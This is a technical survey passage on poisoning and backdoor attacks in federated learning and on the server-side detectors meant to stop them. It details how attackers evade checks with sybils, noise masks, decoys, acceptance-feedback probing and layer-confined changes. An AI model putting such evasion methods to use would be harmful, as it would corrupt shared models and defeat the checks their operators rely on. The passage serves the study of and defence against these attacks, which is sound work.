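If anyone can join a federated system, one attacker can join many times under false identities, called sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested how many sybils it takes to overpower honest clients. Ten honest clients each held MNIST images of a different digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. With one malicious client, the finished model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it read 96.2% as 7s, because the attacker then had twice the influence of the only honest client with 1s.

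Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on sybils having a common goal. Honest clients each have their own data, so Fung and colleagues expect malicious updates to resemble each other more than honest ones do. In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Two sybils may send different updates in one round by chance, but their totals drift the same way.
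2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of totals, using the output-layer parameters that matter most to the predictions.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$. Where $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, which protects honest clients who happen to resemble a sybil.
4. It gives client $i$ the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all the weights by the largest one.
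5. It pushes the weights towards the extremes. In the standard setting, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, and an honest client's highest similarity is 0.3, with one of the sybils. Step 3 reduces the 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.09. The honest client's weight is then 0.91 and each sybil's is 0.05. After the last two steps, the honest client's weight is 1 and each sybil's is 0.

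FoolsGold doesn't require the server to know how many attackers there are, or most clients to be honest. It still worked when 990 sybils joined 10 honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because there were no accomplices sending similar updates, and in one such test it mistook an honest client for an accomplice and penalised it. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum. In their main experiments, they switched off the history in step 1 and the selection of important parameters in step 2, so they mostly tested a simpler method than the one described.

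Fung and colleagues also describe a way around their defence. Suppose two sybils both want to send (10, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1. One adds (−1, 10) and the other subtracts it, so they send (9, 11) and (11, −9). These are at right angles, with a similarity of 0, but they still sum to (20, 2), so the average doesn't change. The updates are now 41% longer, which a limit on length might catch.

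### Outlier filters: attackers who are too different

Most other detectors rely on malicious updates standing apart from the rest. *RFLBAT* (2022) first reduces each update to a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most and keeps only each update's position along them. The server then groups the results with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and removes the group it classifies as malicious.

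*RFLBAT* reports better results than earlier aggregation rules across different numbers of attackers and clients and degrees of non-IID data. Wan and colleagues tested the method against model replacement, which scales up a malicious update, with 4 malicious clients among the 20 in each round. On CIFAR-10 it caught 97.5% of the malicious updates and rejected 1.25% of the honest ones. On MNIST it caught every malicious update but rejected 19% of the honest ones.

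The projection helps only if the backdoor is among the largest differences between updates. Suppose honest updates range from (−10, 0) to (10, 0) because the clients have different data, and a backdoor adds 1 to the second number. Principal component analysis will keep the first number and discard the second, along with the backdoor.

Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, address this with a different kind of distance. They cut each update into fragments, such as the parameters of one image filter, and compute the Mahalanobis distance of each fragment $m$ from the average $\bar m$:

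$$d = \sqrt{(m-\bar m)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (m-\bar m)} .$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much fragments normally vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 5 in the first number and 0.1 in the second, a deviation of 5 in the first counts as 1, whereas a deviation of 1 in the second counts as 10. The server then removes a fixed number of clients with the most outlying fragments. This number is based on an estimate of how many attackers there are, so in a round without attackers the server removes only honest clients.

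The two families of detectors make opposite assumptions about honest updates. Mi and colleagues expect them to have similar sizes and directions and treat outliers as suspect, while Fung and colleagues expect them to be diverse and treat similar updates as suspect. An outlier filter will tend to keep the attackers when they are bunched together and honest clients are scattered. Fung and colleagues saw Multi-Krum do this, removing honest clients on non-IID data. FoolsGold gives a single attacker full weight when its update is far from a tight group of honest ones.

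*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) tested Bagdasaryan's penalised attack against existing defences and found that the right assumption for a defence to make depends on the data. One of these defences was adaptive federated averaging, an outlier filter that works when honest models lie at similar distances from the shared model. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | Reddit (non-IID) | CIFAR-10 (near-IID) | Network traffic |
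| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FoolsGold worked only on Reddit posts, where people write about different things. Adaptive federated averaging worked only on CIFAR-10, where each client had a random set of images. Neither worked on traffic from household devices.

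Fung and colleagues had reported attack rates below 1% on IID data too. Their attackers trained in the ordinary way on mislabelled examples, which made their updates distinctive even when all clients had similar data. Nguyen's attackers trained with a penalty for unusual updates, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

### FLDetector and DeepSight

FLDetector, published in 2022, avoids choosing between these premises by comparing each client with its own past. The server predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones and flags the client if the predictions are wrong for several rounds. This works only if poisoning makes a client's behaviour inconsistent over time. In Wan and colleagues' tests of model replacement, FLDetector caught every malicious update on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

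A detector that checks how each client's updates change over time has little to detect if an attacker's updates change as smoothly as an honest client's. It also needs clients to return often. In the digit experiments by Sun and colleagues, each client represented one writer and took part only about once every 113 rounds. Over that many rounds, the shared model changes a lot, and so does the update an honest client should send.

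DeepSight, also from 2022, examines each submitted model's internal structure and outputs for signs of what the client trained on. The server groups the models by these signs, removes groups that appear to contain harmful backdoors, and clips the remaining updates. This is meant to keep honest clients with unusual data, whom a plain outlier filter would reject.

DeepSight works only if poisoned training data change a model differently from unusual honest data. Wan and colleagues found that it missed every malicious update in a model replacement attack on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time. On CIFAR-100 they also tested CerP, a 2023 attack that adjusts the trigger so the model has to change less. DeepSight caught 97.5% of those updates but rejected 57% of the honest ones. It also took about 102 seconds per round, compared with 2 for plain averaging.

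These comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival defence, MARS, and the detectors' original experiments may have used more favourable settings. Still, in their tests, detectors published in 2022 missed model replacement, an attack from 2018, on some datasets.

### FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a filter will miss some attackers, because an attacker can control both the direction and the length of an update. FLAME therefore uses the filter only against updates that point in an unusual direction, which they expect to do the most damage. It clips the rest to limit scaled-up updates, then adds noise to disrupt whatever remains of a backdoor. The procedure for $n$ clients is:

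1. **Filter.** The server computes the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of submissions. It passes these distances to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything else an outlier. A group must contain at least $n/2 + 1$ clients, so there can be only one. The server rejects everyone outside it.
2. **Clip.** The server finds the median length $S$ of all $n$ updates, including the rejected ones. It multiplies each accepted update $u_i$ by $\min(1, S/\|u_i\|)$, so none is longer than $S$.
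3. **Average and add noise.** The server averages the accepted updates and adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S$.

Two of FLAME's design choices respond to earlier failures. First, it treats every client outside the majority as an outlier, however many kinds of attack there are. Some older detectors always split clients into two groups and reject the smaller one, even when no client is malicious. Attackers can also exploit a fixed number of groups by planting several different backdoors, or by sending decoy updates so unusual that the algorithm groups the real backdoors with the honest updates. Second, FLAME sets its clipping limit at the median length of all clients' updates, so an honest majority keeps the limit within the range of honest lengths.

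In this invented example, eight clients send updates for two parameters, and a positive second number strengthens the backdoor. Clients A to E are honest, and E's update works against the backdoor because E has correctly labelled examples of the triggered inputs. The example compares the directions of the updates, whereas FLAME's published pseudocode compares whole models.

| Client | Update | Length | Direction | Filter | After clipping |
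| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, honest | (10, 0) | 10.0 | 0° | keeps | (10, 0) |
| B, honest | (8, 1) | 8.1 | 7° | keeps | (8, 1) |
| C, honest | (12, 1) | 12.0 | 5° | keeps | (10.1, 0.8) |
| D, honest | (9, 0) | 9.0 | 0° | keeps | (9, 0) |
| E, honest | (2, −9) | 9.2 | −77° | rejects | – |
| F, malicious | (3, 10) | 10.4 | 73° | rejects | – |
| G, malicious | (40, 8) | 40.8 | 11° | keeps | (9.9, 2.0) |
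| H, malicious | (10, 2) | 10.2 | 11° | keeps | (9.9, 2.0) |

A group needs at least five members. Six updates lie within about 11 degrees of each other, and no gap between neighbouring updates separates the attackers from the honest clients. E and F lie far from the rest. The median length is 10.1, so clipping cuts G to a quarter of its length and makes it identical to H.

Averaging all eight updates would give (11.75, 1.63). FLAME's average, before noise, is (9.48, 0.97), which weakens the backdoor by about 40%. The five honest updates alone would average (8.2, −1.4), which points away from the backdoor, but the filter rejected E, the only client whose update opposed it.

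With $\lambda = 0.01$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and barely affects the 0.97. Noise large enough to hide that value would disturb the first parameter just as much. A real backdoor depends on many parameters, so modest noise in all of them may damage it more than this example suggests.

### How much noise FLAME needs

Nguyen and colleagues take the size of the noise from differential privacy:

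$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} ,$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. They reason that a sufficiently private model comes out nearly the same whether or not its training data contained poisoned examples, and so has no backdoor.

The formula gives little protection at usable noise levels. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8. The paper's network-traffic model has about 507,000 parameters, so the noise would be roughly 3,450 times as long as a typical update and would ruin the model. Shrinking the noise to the length of one update would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 3,450, and differential privacy guarantees practically nothing at that level. The proof also relies on an approximation to get from the clients' updates to the clipping limit, and it covers only linear models, so the evidence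 for FLAME on neural networks is experimental.

Those experiments do show that the three steps together work better than noise alone. On network traffic, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which reduced accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

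FLAME reduced the success rate of Bagdasaryan's penalised attack to 0% on all three datasets. On the text and traffic datasets, accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than in the same runs without a defence. FLAME also reduced the success rate of Wang's backdoors on rare inputs from 42.8% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

Another test shows that the filter may contribute little against an adaptive attacker. Nguyen and colleagues gave 80 of 200 clients varying amounts of poisoned data, so that their models filled the gap between honest and obviously malicious ones. With the filter alone, the backdoor succeeded every time, because the filter rejected only honest clients. About two-thirds of the accepted models were malicious. The complete FLAME defence reduced success to 0%, although only 5.7% of the clients it rejected were malicious. Clipping and noise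 evidently stopped the attack, helped by the weaker backdoors in poisoned models that are close to honest ones. A later attack nevertheless defeated FLAME with two malicious clients out of 20.

### Honest clients who look suspicious

Wan and colleagues found that FLAME stopped model replacement on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but rejected 31.25% of honest updates on each dataset. This rate is probably due to FLAME's minimum group size rather than non-IID data, since it was the same when the data were almost IID. Each round had 16 honest and 4 malicious clients, and FLAME's group must contain at least 11 of the 20. If it keeps the 11 closest together and all of them are honest, it rejects the 4 attackers and the other 5 honest clients, who are 31.25% of the 16.

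Wan and colleagues showed the effect of non-IID data more clearly in a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, by making the clients' data progressively less alike. They used the 3DFed attack, which adapts to the server's checks. The table gives the share of honest updates each detector rejected. Smaller values of α mean more uneven data.

| Detector | α = 10 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
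| FoolsGold | 0% | 0.25% | 68.75% | 60.63% |
| DeepSight | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| FLAME | 31.25% | 55.63% | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| RFLBAT | 11.25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| FLDetector | 100% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

FoolsGold rejected almost no honest updates when clients had similar data, and over 60% when they didn't. At α = 0.5, it rejected an average of 11 of the 16 honest clients and none of the attackers. A random uneven split can give several honest clients the same dominant class, and their updates then look like collusion. In one round that Wan and colleagues examined, cosine similarities between honest clients ranged from −0.54 or lower to 0.77 or higher. In Fung's main experiments, only one honest client had each class, which may explain the idea that FoolsGold works best on non-IID data.

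FLAME's rate of 56.25% is 9 of the 16 honest clients, which again fits a group of 11. If the group includes all 4 attackers, it has room for only 7 honest clients, and the server rejects the other 9. FLAME caught every attacker at α = 10 and almost none at the other settings, so non-IID data made it reject more honest clients by letting attackers take their places in the group.

RFLBAT and FLDetector seem to improve as the data become more uneven, but at α = 0.5 and 0.2 they accepted every client, including the attackers. On nearly IID data, FLDetector rejected all the honest clients and accepted all the attackers. Wan and colleagues suspect that 3DFed needs to change its models less on such data, which would make its updates more predictable than honest ones. 3DFed was active throughout, so the attack, rather than the data, may have caused some of the rejections.

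Rejecting honest clients barely changes clean accuracy. When FLAME rejected almost a third of them under model replacement, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.9%, against 85.2% for a defence that rejected none, because the remaining clients still had plenty of examples of all ten classes. The model does worse on inputs that appear only in the rejected clients' data, like the WOW planes that Krum's model failed to recognise.

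### Splitting the trigger

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger among colluding clients. For images, the trigger is four short bars near the top-left corner. Each of four malicious clients adds a different bar to its poisoned images, and all four label those images with the same target class. After the server combines their updates, the finished model predicts that class when all four bars appear together.

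In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), the malicious clients train on different images, so their updates should resemble each other less, which would make them harder for a detector such as FoolsGold to catch. Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was stronger and lasted longer than an attack in which one attacker used the whole trigger. DBA became a standard test for new defences. Nguyen and colleagues reported that FLAME reduced DBA's success rate from 93.8% to 3.2%.

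Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, pointed out a flaw in the original comparison, which tested four attackers who each had a piece of the trigger against a single attacker who had the whole trigger. Four attackers send more poisoned updates than one, so their advantage might have nothing to do with splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared split and whole triggers using the same attackers.

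They ran that comparison themselves, with three main arrangements:

- One malicious client uses the whole trigger.
- Four malicious clients all use the whole trigger.
- Four malicious clients use one piece each.

The first two differ only in the number of attackers, and the last two only in how the attackers use the trigger. Each comparison used the same clients, data and random choice of participants, and Lian and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. In the main experiments the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round, and attacks lasted 200 rounds. Of the project's 875 runs, 20 did not finish.

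Adding attackers increased the success rate in every configuration and with every seed, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and whole triggers were tuned equally. Without equal tuning, the split trigger's success rate was up to 56 points lower on small networks, because Lian and colleagues had chosen the amount of local training to suit the whole trigger. More training removed that gap.

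They also partly reproduced DBA's own setup, in which attackers send scaled-up updates one after another. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had sent a single such update, as the original claim would predict. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger beat that lone attacker by 22.8 points, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of DBA's advantage in this setting therefore came from sending four updates instead of one.

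Splitting didn't get more updates past the server's filters either. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with four attackers. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean examples.

| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, whole | Malicious updates accepted, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
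| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

All three defences accepted slightly fewer updates from the split attack, and its success rate was lower. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, they kept the success rate of every version below 3%. Making updates less similar should help an attacker most against FoolsGold, but Lian and colleagues did not test that detector. It is still unknown whether splitting evades FoolsGold, because the original test of DBA against it also compared four attackers with one.

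The split trigger's advantage depends on where its pieces are placed. DBA puts its four bars a few pixels apart. Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image and again compared four attackers using pieces with four using the whole trigger. The table gives the split trigger's lead over the whole trigger, in percentage points, after 100 rounds of honest training.

| Images and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
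| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |

With the bars in the corners, the split trigger outperformed the whole trigger with every seed in all four settings. Lian and colleagues added these tests after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory. Moving the bars to the corners changes both their separation and their absolute position, so the cause of the advantage is unclear. On two small networks, the corner version did about 63 points worse than the whole trigger, though the researchers did not retry it with more local training. The tests against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust appear to have used only the compact layout.

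Split training also produced several triggers that each partly worked, which isn't what DBA's design suggests. The best single bar was typically 86% as effective as the whole trigger, compared with 19% when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that used DBA as a test, and none had measured whether individual pieces still worked, so a low success rate for the full trigger in those papers doesn't rule out a working piece. In Lian and colleagues' own repair experiments on CIFAR-10, no piece kept working after the full trigger had stopped.

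## 2023 to 2026: attackers who adapt to the acceptance check

An attacker who knows the server's acceptance check can prepare for it, as with Bagdasaryan's penalised loss. But a company that runs a federated system has little reason to publish what its server measures.

Starting in 2023, researchers designed attacks for attackers who don't know the server's acceptance check. Some of these attackers observe how the server treats each update and adjust the next one. Others make their updates resemble honest ones in every property the server is likely to measure.

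### Feedback from the next shared model

The server doesn't tell clients whether it accepted their updates, but it has to send them the next shared model, which includes only the updates it accepted.

Suppose an attacker finds a parameter that honest clients hardly ever change, and sends an update that raises it by 0.20. The size of the rise in the new model depends on how the server treated the update:

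| What the server did with 20 updates | Rise in the parameter |
| --- | --- |
| Averaged them all | 0.01 |
| Cut the attacker's update to half its length, then averaged | 0.005 |
| Rejected ten honest clients and averaged the rest | 0.02 |
| Adopted the attacker's update alone, as Krum can | 0.20 |
| Rejected the attacker's update | 0 |
| Took the median of each parameter | 0 |

The attacker can't tell whether the server rejected its update or took a median of all the updates, although a median may have let through part of its update in other parameters. The attacker can also test whether the backdoor works in the new model, but this is less precise because an accepted update may still be too weak to change any predictions.

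An attacker who can clearly tell whether each update was accepted can find a secret limit quickly. Each attempt can halve the range in which the limit might lie, so ten attempts narrow it about a thousandfold. The search is harder in real systems because the attacker has to wait until the server selects a malicious client again, and some limits, such as FLAME's median update length, change every round. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the search, because it hides individual updates from the server but leaves the new model visible to the clients.

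### 3DFed

Li, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *3DFed*, built an attack around this kind of feedback. The malicious clients implant recognisable changes, called indicators, in their backdoored models and look for traces of them in the next shared model. They then adjust three kinds of camouflage:

- **Constrained training.** A penalty keeps each backdoored model close to the current shared model, so the update isn't unusually long.
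- **Noise masks.** Each malicious client adds different noise to its update, which makes the updates less alike. Fung's example of two sybils, one adding what the other subtracts, shows how such additions can cancel out when the server averages.
- **Decoys.** The attackers also submit updates so unusual that the ones with the backdoor seem normal by comparison.

Decoys work because many detectors judge each client relative to the others. Suppose honest updates have anomaly scores between 0 and 2 and a backdoored update scores 4. An algorithm that divides the updates into two groups may well isolate the backdoored one. If a decoy scores 40, the algorithm will isolate the decoy instead and group the backdoored update with the honest ones. Some detectors, such as RFLBAT, keep only the directions in which updates vary most. A decoy can mislead them by differing enormously from the other updates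 in a direction unrelated to the backdoor.

Li, Ye and colleagues report that the complete attack evaded DeepSight, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLDetector and RFLBAT, which look for quite different traces. Wan and colleagues later tested 3DFed themselves, with 4 malicious clients among the 20 in each round, and measured these attack success rates:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
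| None | 77.2% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 85.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 73.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| RFLBAT | 74.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 74.0% | 95.2% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 62.3% | 98.9% | 10.6% |
| FLAME | 91.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% |

On MNIST, none of these defences rejected any of 3DFed's malicious updates, and the backdoor worked better under FLAME than with no defence at all. FLAME had rejected updates from 9 of the 16 honest clients, which raised the attackers' share of the remaining updates from 20% to 36%. On CIFAR-100, however, FLAME rejected every malicious update. It is unclear why the results differed.

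### Adjusting the camouflage each round

*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) uses feedback to decide how much to camouflage an update. The server rejects an update with too little camouflage, but too much leaves only a weak backdoor.

Their attacker trains several models on local data, some with poisoned examples and some without, and then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on triggered images. Applied to the new shared model, the classifier gives a number $v_t$ between 0 and 1, the share of triggered images on which that model behaves like a poisoned one. The attacker's next loss is

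$$L = L_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t L_{\text{prox}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \bar v ,$$

where $L_{\text{pois}}$ measures errors on the poisoned data, $L_{\text{prox}}$ measures distance from the previous shared model, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v_t$ over the last few rounds. If $\bar v$ is 0.2, the camouflage has a weight of 0.8. If later updates get through and $\bar v$ rises to 0.9, the weight falls to 0.1 and the attacker concentrates on the backdoor.

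The classifier is meant to detect a backdoor before the backdoor changes any predictions. For instance, a model might become slightly more confident that a frog image containing the trigger shows a bird, while still labelling it a frog. McGaughey and colleagues also tried using the attack success rate as the signal. The updates still passed the acceptance check, but the success rate stayed near zero at first, so the attacker kept imitating the shared model more than necessary.

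The experiments used nine aggregation rules and ten clients, one of them malicious. Among these rules, RFA computes a geometric median of the clients' updates, AlignIns rejects clients whose updates point in unusual directions, and RLR reduces the influence of updates that disagree with the rest. The table compares the attack's success rate with that of ordinary data poisoning.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
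| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| RLR | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| RFA | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| FoolsGold | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

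Four rules stopped ordinary poisoning almost completely: Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AlignIns. All four choose some clients and discard the others. The adaptive attacker got past all of them, though AlignIns still limited the damage on CIFAR-10. RFA and FoolsGold had barely resisted ordinary poisoning, so adapting the attack could add little.

The attack's success depended on the measure of distance. McGaughey and colleagues tried three and reported the best one for each rule, but an attacker who doesn't know the rule couldn't make that choice. When the attacker used cosine similarity to imitate the shared model's direction, success on CIFAR-10 was below 4% against all four selective rules. The Huber loss worked reasonably well against every rule, with success rates between 27% and 100%, so an attacker could use it without knowing the rule.

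The clients all had IID data, which makes honest updates more alike and should make an attacker easier to spot. But the malicious client was one of ten and took part in every round, so it received frequent and fairly strong feedback. The experiments don't include an attacker who used a fixed amount of camouflage, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback rather than the camouflage alone.

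### CerP: imitation and a better trigger

CerP, short for Cerberus Poisoning, doesn't rely on feedback about acceptance. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, assume that the attackers can't see the aggregation rule or the honest updates but can share their own models with each other. Each malicious client $i$ first trains an honest model $h_i^{\text{nor}}$ to imitate. It then trains the model $h_i$ that it will submit, and the group minimises

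$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{trig}} + \alpha \sum_i \|h_i - h_i^{\text{nor}}\| + \beta \sum_{i \ne j} \cos(h_i, h_j) .$$

The first two terms measure errors on clean and triggered examples. The term with $\alpha$ keeps each model near its honest counterpart, and the term with $\beta$ makes the malicious models less similar to each other to evade FoolsGold. The attackers also adjust the trigger, within a set distance of its original form, so that the model can learn it more easily.

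Lyu and colleagues justify the adjustable trigger with a lower bound on how much a backdoor must change the model. Take a triggered input on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's output. Let $\epsilon$ be the further distortion needed for a clean model to give the same output. For each layer,

$$\|h^{\text{mal}} - g\| \ge \frac{\nu\,\|\epsilon\|}{D} - r ,$$

where $g$ is the previous shared model, $\nu$ depends on the honest model's parameters, $D$ is the largest distance between a clean and a poisoned sample, and $r$ shrinks to zero as training converges. A well-chosen trigger leaves a small $\epsilon$, so the model needs to change less. The change can vanish entirely only if the clean model already responds to the trigger as the attacker wants.

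The bound implies that a backdoor generally leaves some trace in the parameters, but a server may still be unable to find it, because honest training also changes the parameters, often by more than the backdoor does.

Lyu and colleagues tested CerP against 13 defences. On LOAN, a dataset for predicting credit risk, an ordinary attack with identical triggers failed completely against eight of the 14 configurations, while CerP succeeded at least 99.97% of the time against those eight. When they removed the trigger adjustment, CerP's success against all eight fell to 0%. Removing either of the two penalties that camouflage the updates made practically no difference, so CerP's success on this dataset came almost entirely from adjusting the trigger. Dao and colleagues found that an optimised trigger can fool even a clean model, so some of this success may not be due to a backdoor.

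The distance penalty mattered more on Fashion-MNIST. Without it, success against Krum was 62.5%, compared with 94.8% when only the similarity penalty was missing.

*A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses "adaptive" to mean that the attacker fits the trigger to how the shared model changes during training, so that the backdoor lasts longer. An attacker who does this might not try to pass an acceptance check.

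Two groups tested CerP independently and got conflicting results. Lyu and colleagues report a 99.3% success rate against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-100, whereas Wan and colleagues report 1.1% and say that Multi-Krum rejected every malicious update. Both used a ResNet-18 network with 4 malicious clients among 20. In Lyu's experiments, Multi-Krum offered little protection even against the ordinary attack without camouflage, which succeeded 88.1% of the time. Differences in how the two groups divided the data may be responsible for the conflict.

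Wan and colleagues also found that Multi-Krum and FLAME both caught every CerP update on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The result is more credible because Wan and colleagues had no reason to favour defences that compete with their own, MARS.

### DarkFed: more attackers, without any data

Li, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DarkFed*, some of whom also worked on MARS, began with a weakness in earlier attacks. They protected a server with norm clipping alone and measured the success rates of two attacks as the share of malicious clients fell:

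| Attack | 20% malicious | 1% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model replacement | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| 3DFed | 98.7% | 0.5% |

They suggest that honest clients' contributions outweigh the backdoor when there are so few attackers. Camouflage can get an update accepted, but it doesn't give the update more influence. Wang's attackers, however, got past clipping with an even smaller share of clients by using rare natural inputs that honest training seldom corrects.

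In DarkFed, the attacker creates fake clients until they make up about 20% of the total. Fake clients have no training data for the task, so Li, Wan and colleagues tested whether they could train a backdoor without it. They took a trained classifier and fine-tuned it on unrelated images, called a shadow dataset. They trained it to keep its previous outputs on the plain images and to give the target label on images with the trigger.

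Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with photographs of traffic signs as the shadow dataset, 98.4% with one kind of random noise, and 79.6% with a less varied kind. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the result with real CIFAR-10 images. The attack probably works without meaningful pictures because the model only has to link the trigger to the target label.

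The fake clients then imitate honest updates. They keep their updates short by penalising distance from the shared model. They make the cosine similarity between their updates and honest ones close to the similarity among honest updates. They also make their updates less similar to each other. Li, Wan and colleagues report results comparable to those of attacks that use real data.

### The argument from loose coupling

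Wan and colleagues also compared malicious and honest updates directly under 3DFed and found that some malicious updates were shorter than honest ones. When they used principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, the malicious updates were mixed in with the honest ones. The cosine similarity was about −0.08 both between a malicious and an honest update and between two malicious updates.

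As noted earlier, honest pairs range at least from −0.54 to 0.77, so a server can't flag −0.08 as too different without also flagging an honest pair at −0.54, or as too similar without also flagging the one at 0.77.

This is why Wan and colleagues call such statistics loosely coupled with backdoors. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The check measures a property that often accompanies a backdoor, but not the backdoor itself.
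2. The attacker can bring that property into the range of honest updates.
3. The backdoor still works afterwards.

If all three are true, the server accepts a working backdoor.

Length, distance and similarity do not measure the backdoor itself. In the earlier example with 10 million parameters, a shift of length 1.6 could point in any direction, and only some directions would plant the backdoor. This criticism applies less clearly to DeepSight, because it examines a model's outputs, which are closer to the behaviour that matters. Wan and colleagues intended MARS to measure something even more closely tied to the backdoor.

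Whether an attacker can make a property look honest depends partly on what the attacker knows. The attacker can estimate the normal range by training honestly on local data, but the estimate will be poor if other clients' data are very different. The attacker also has to change the right property, as the failure of cosine similarity in McGaughey's experiments shows.

An attacker who changes one property of an update can make another look unusual. In Wan's measurements, honest clients were similar to some clients and very different from others, while malicious clients had a similarity of about −0.08 with every client. A server could look for that uniformity, at least until attackers learned to vary their similarity to other clients.

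Whether the backdoor survives needs testing in each case, because there is good evidence that camouflage can weaken it. On MNIST with no defence, 3DFed succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 99.7% for model replacement with the same number of malicious clients.

Lyu's retest of the small-shift attack from "A Little Is Enough" is a clearer example. On non-IID CIFAR-100 data, and without access to honest updates, the attack succeeded at most 11.2% of the time against 12 of the 14 defence configurations. Some of those defences only clip updates or add noise and rejected nobody, and the ordinary attack succeeded against them more than 70% of the time. The small-shift attackers had therefore restricted their updates so much that the backdoor barely formed.

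An update can pass a statistical check and still contain a backdoor, and experiments show that attackers can often exploit this. That doesn't prove that every check fails, and one that forces attackers to weaken the backdoor or recruit more clients still provides some protection.

### Hiding in a few layers

A neural network processes its input in layers, each with its own parameters. The usual statistics summarise the whole update, so a change confined to a few layers affects them only weakly.

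Take the model with 10 million parameters again, where honest values scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.001. An attacker shifts 1% of the parameters by three standard deviations each and otherwise behaves like an honest client. The distance from the mean then changes as follows:

| Parameters measured | Honest update | Malicious update | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10 million | 3.16 | 3.30 | $\sqrt{1 + 0.01 \times 3^2} \approx 1.04$ |
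| The 100,000 shifted ones | 0.32 | 1.00 | $\sqrt{1 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$ |

Real honest updates differ in length by far more than 4% because clients have different data. A threefold increase in one layer stands out much more, but the server can detect it only by checking that layer separately.

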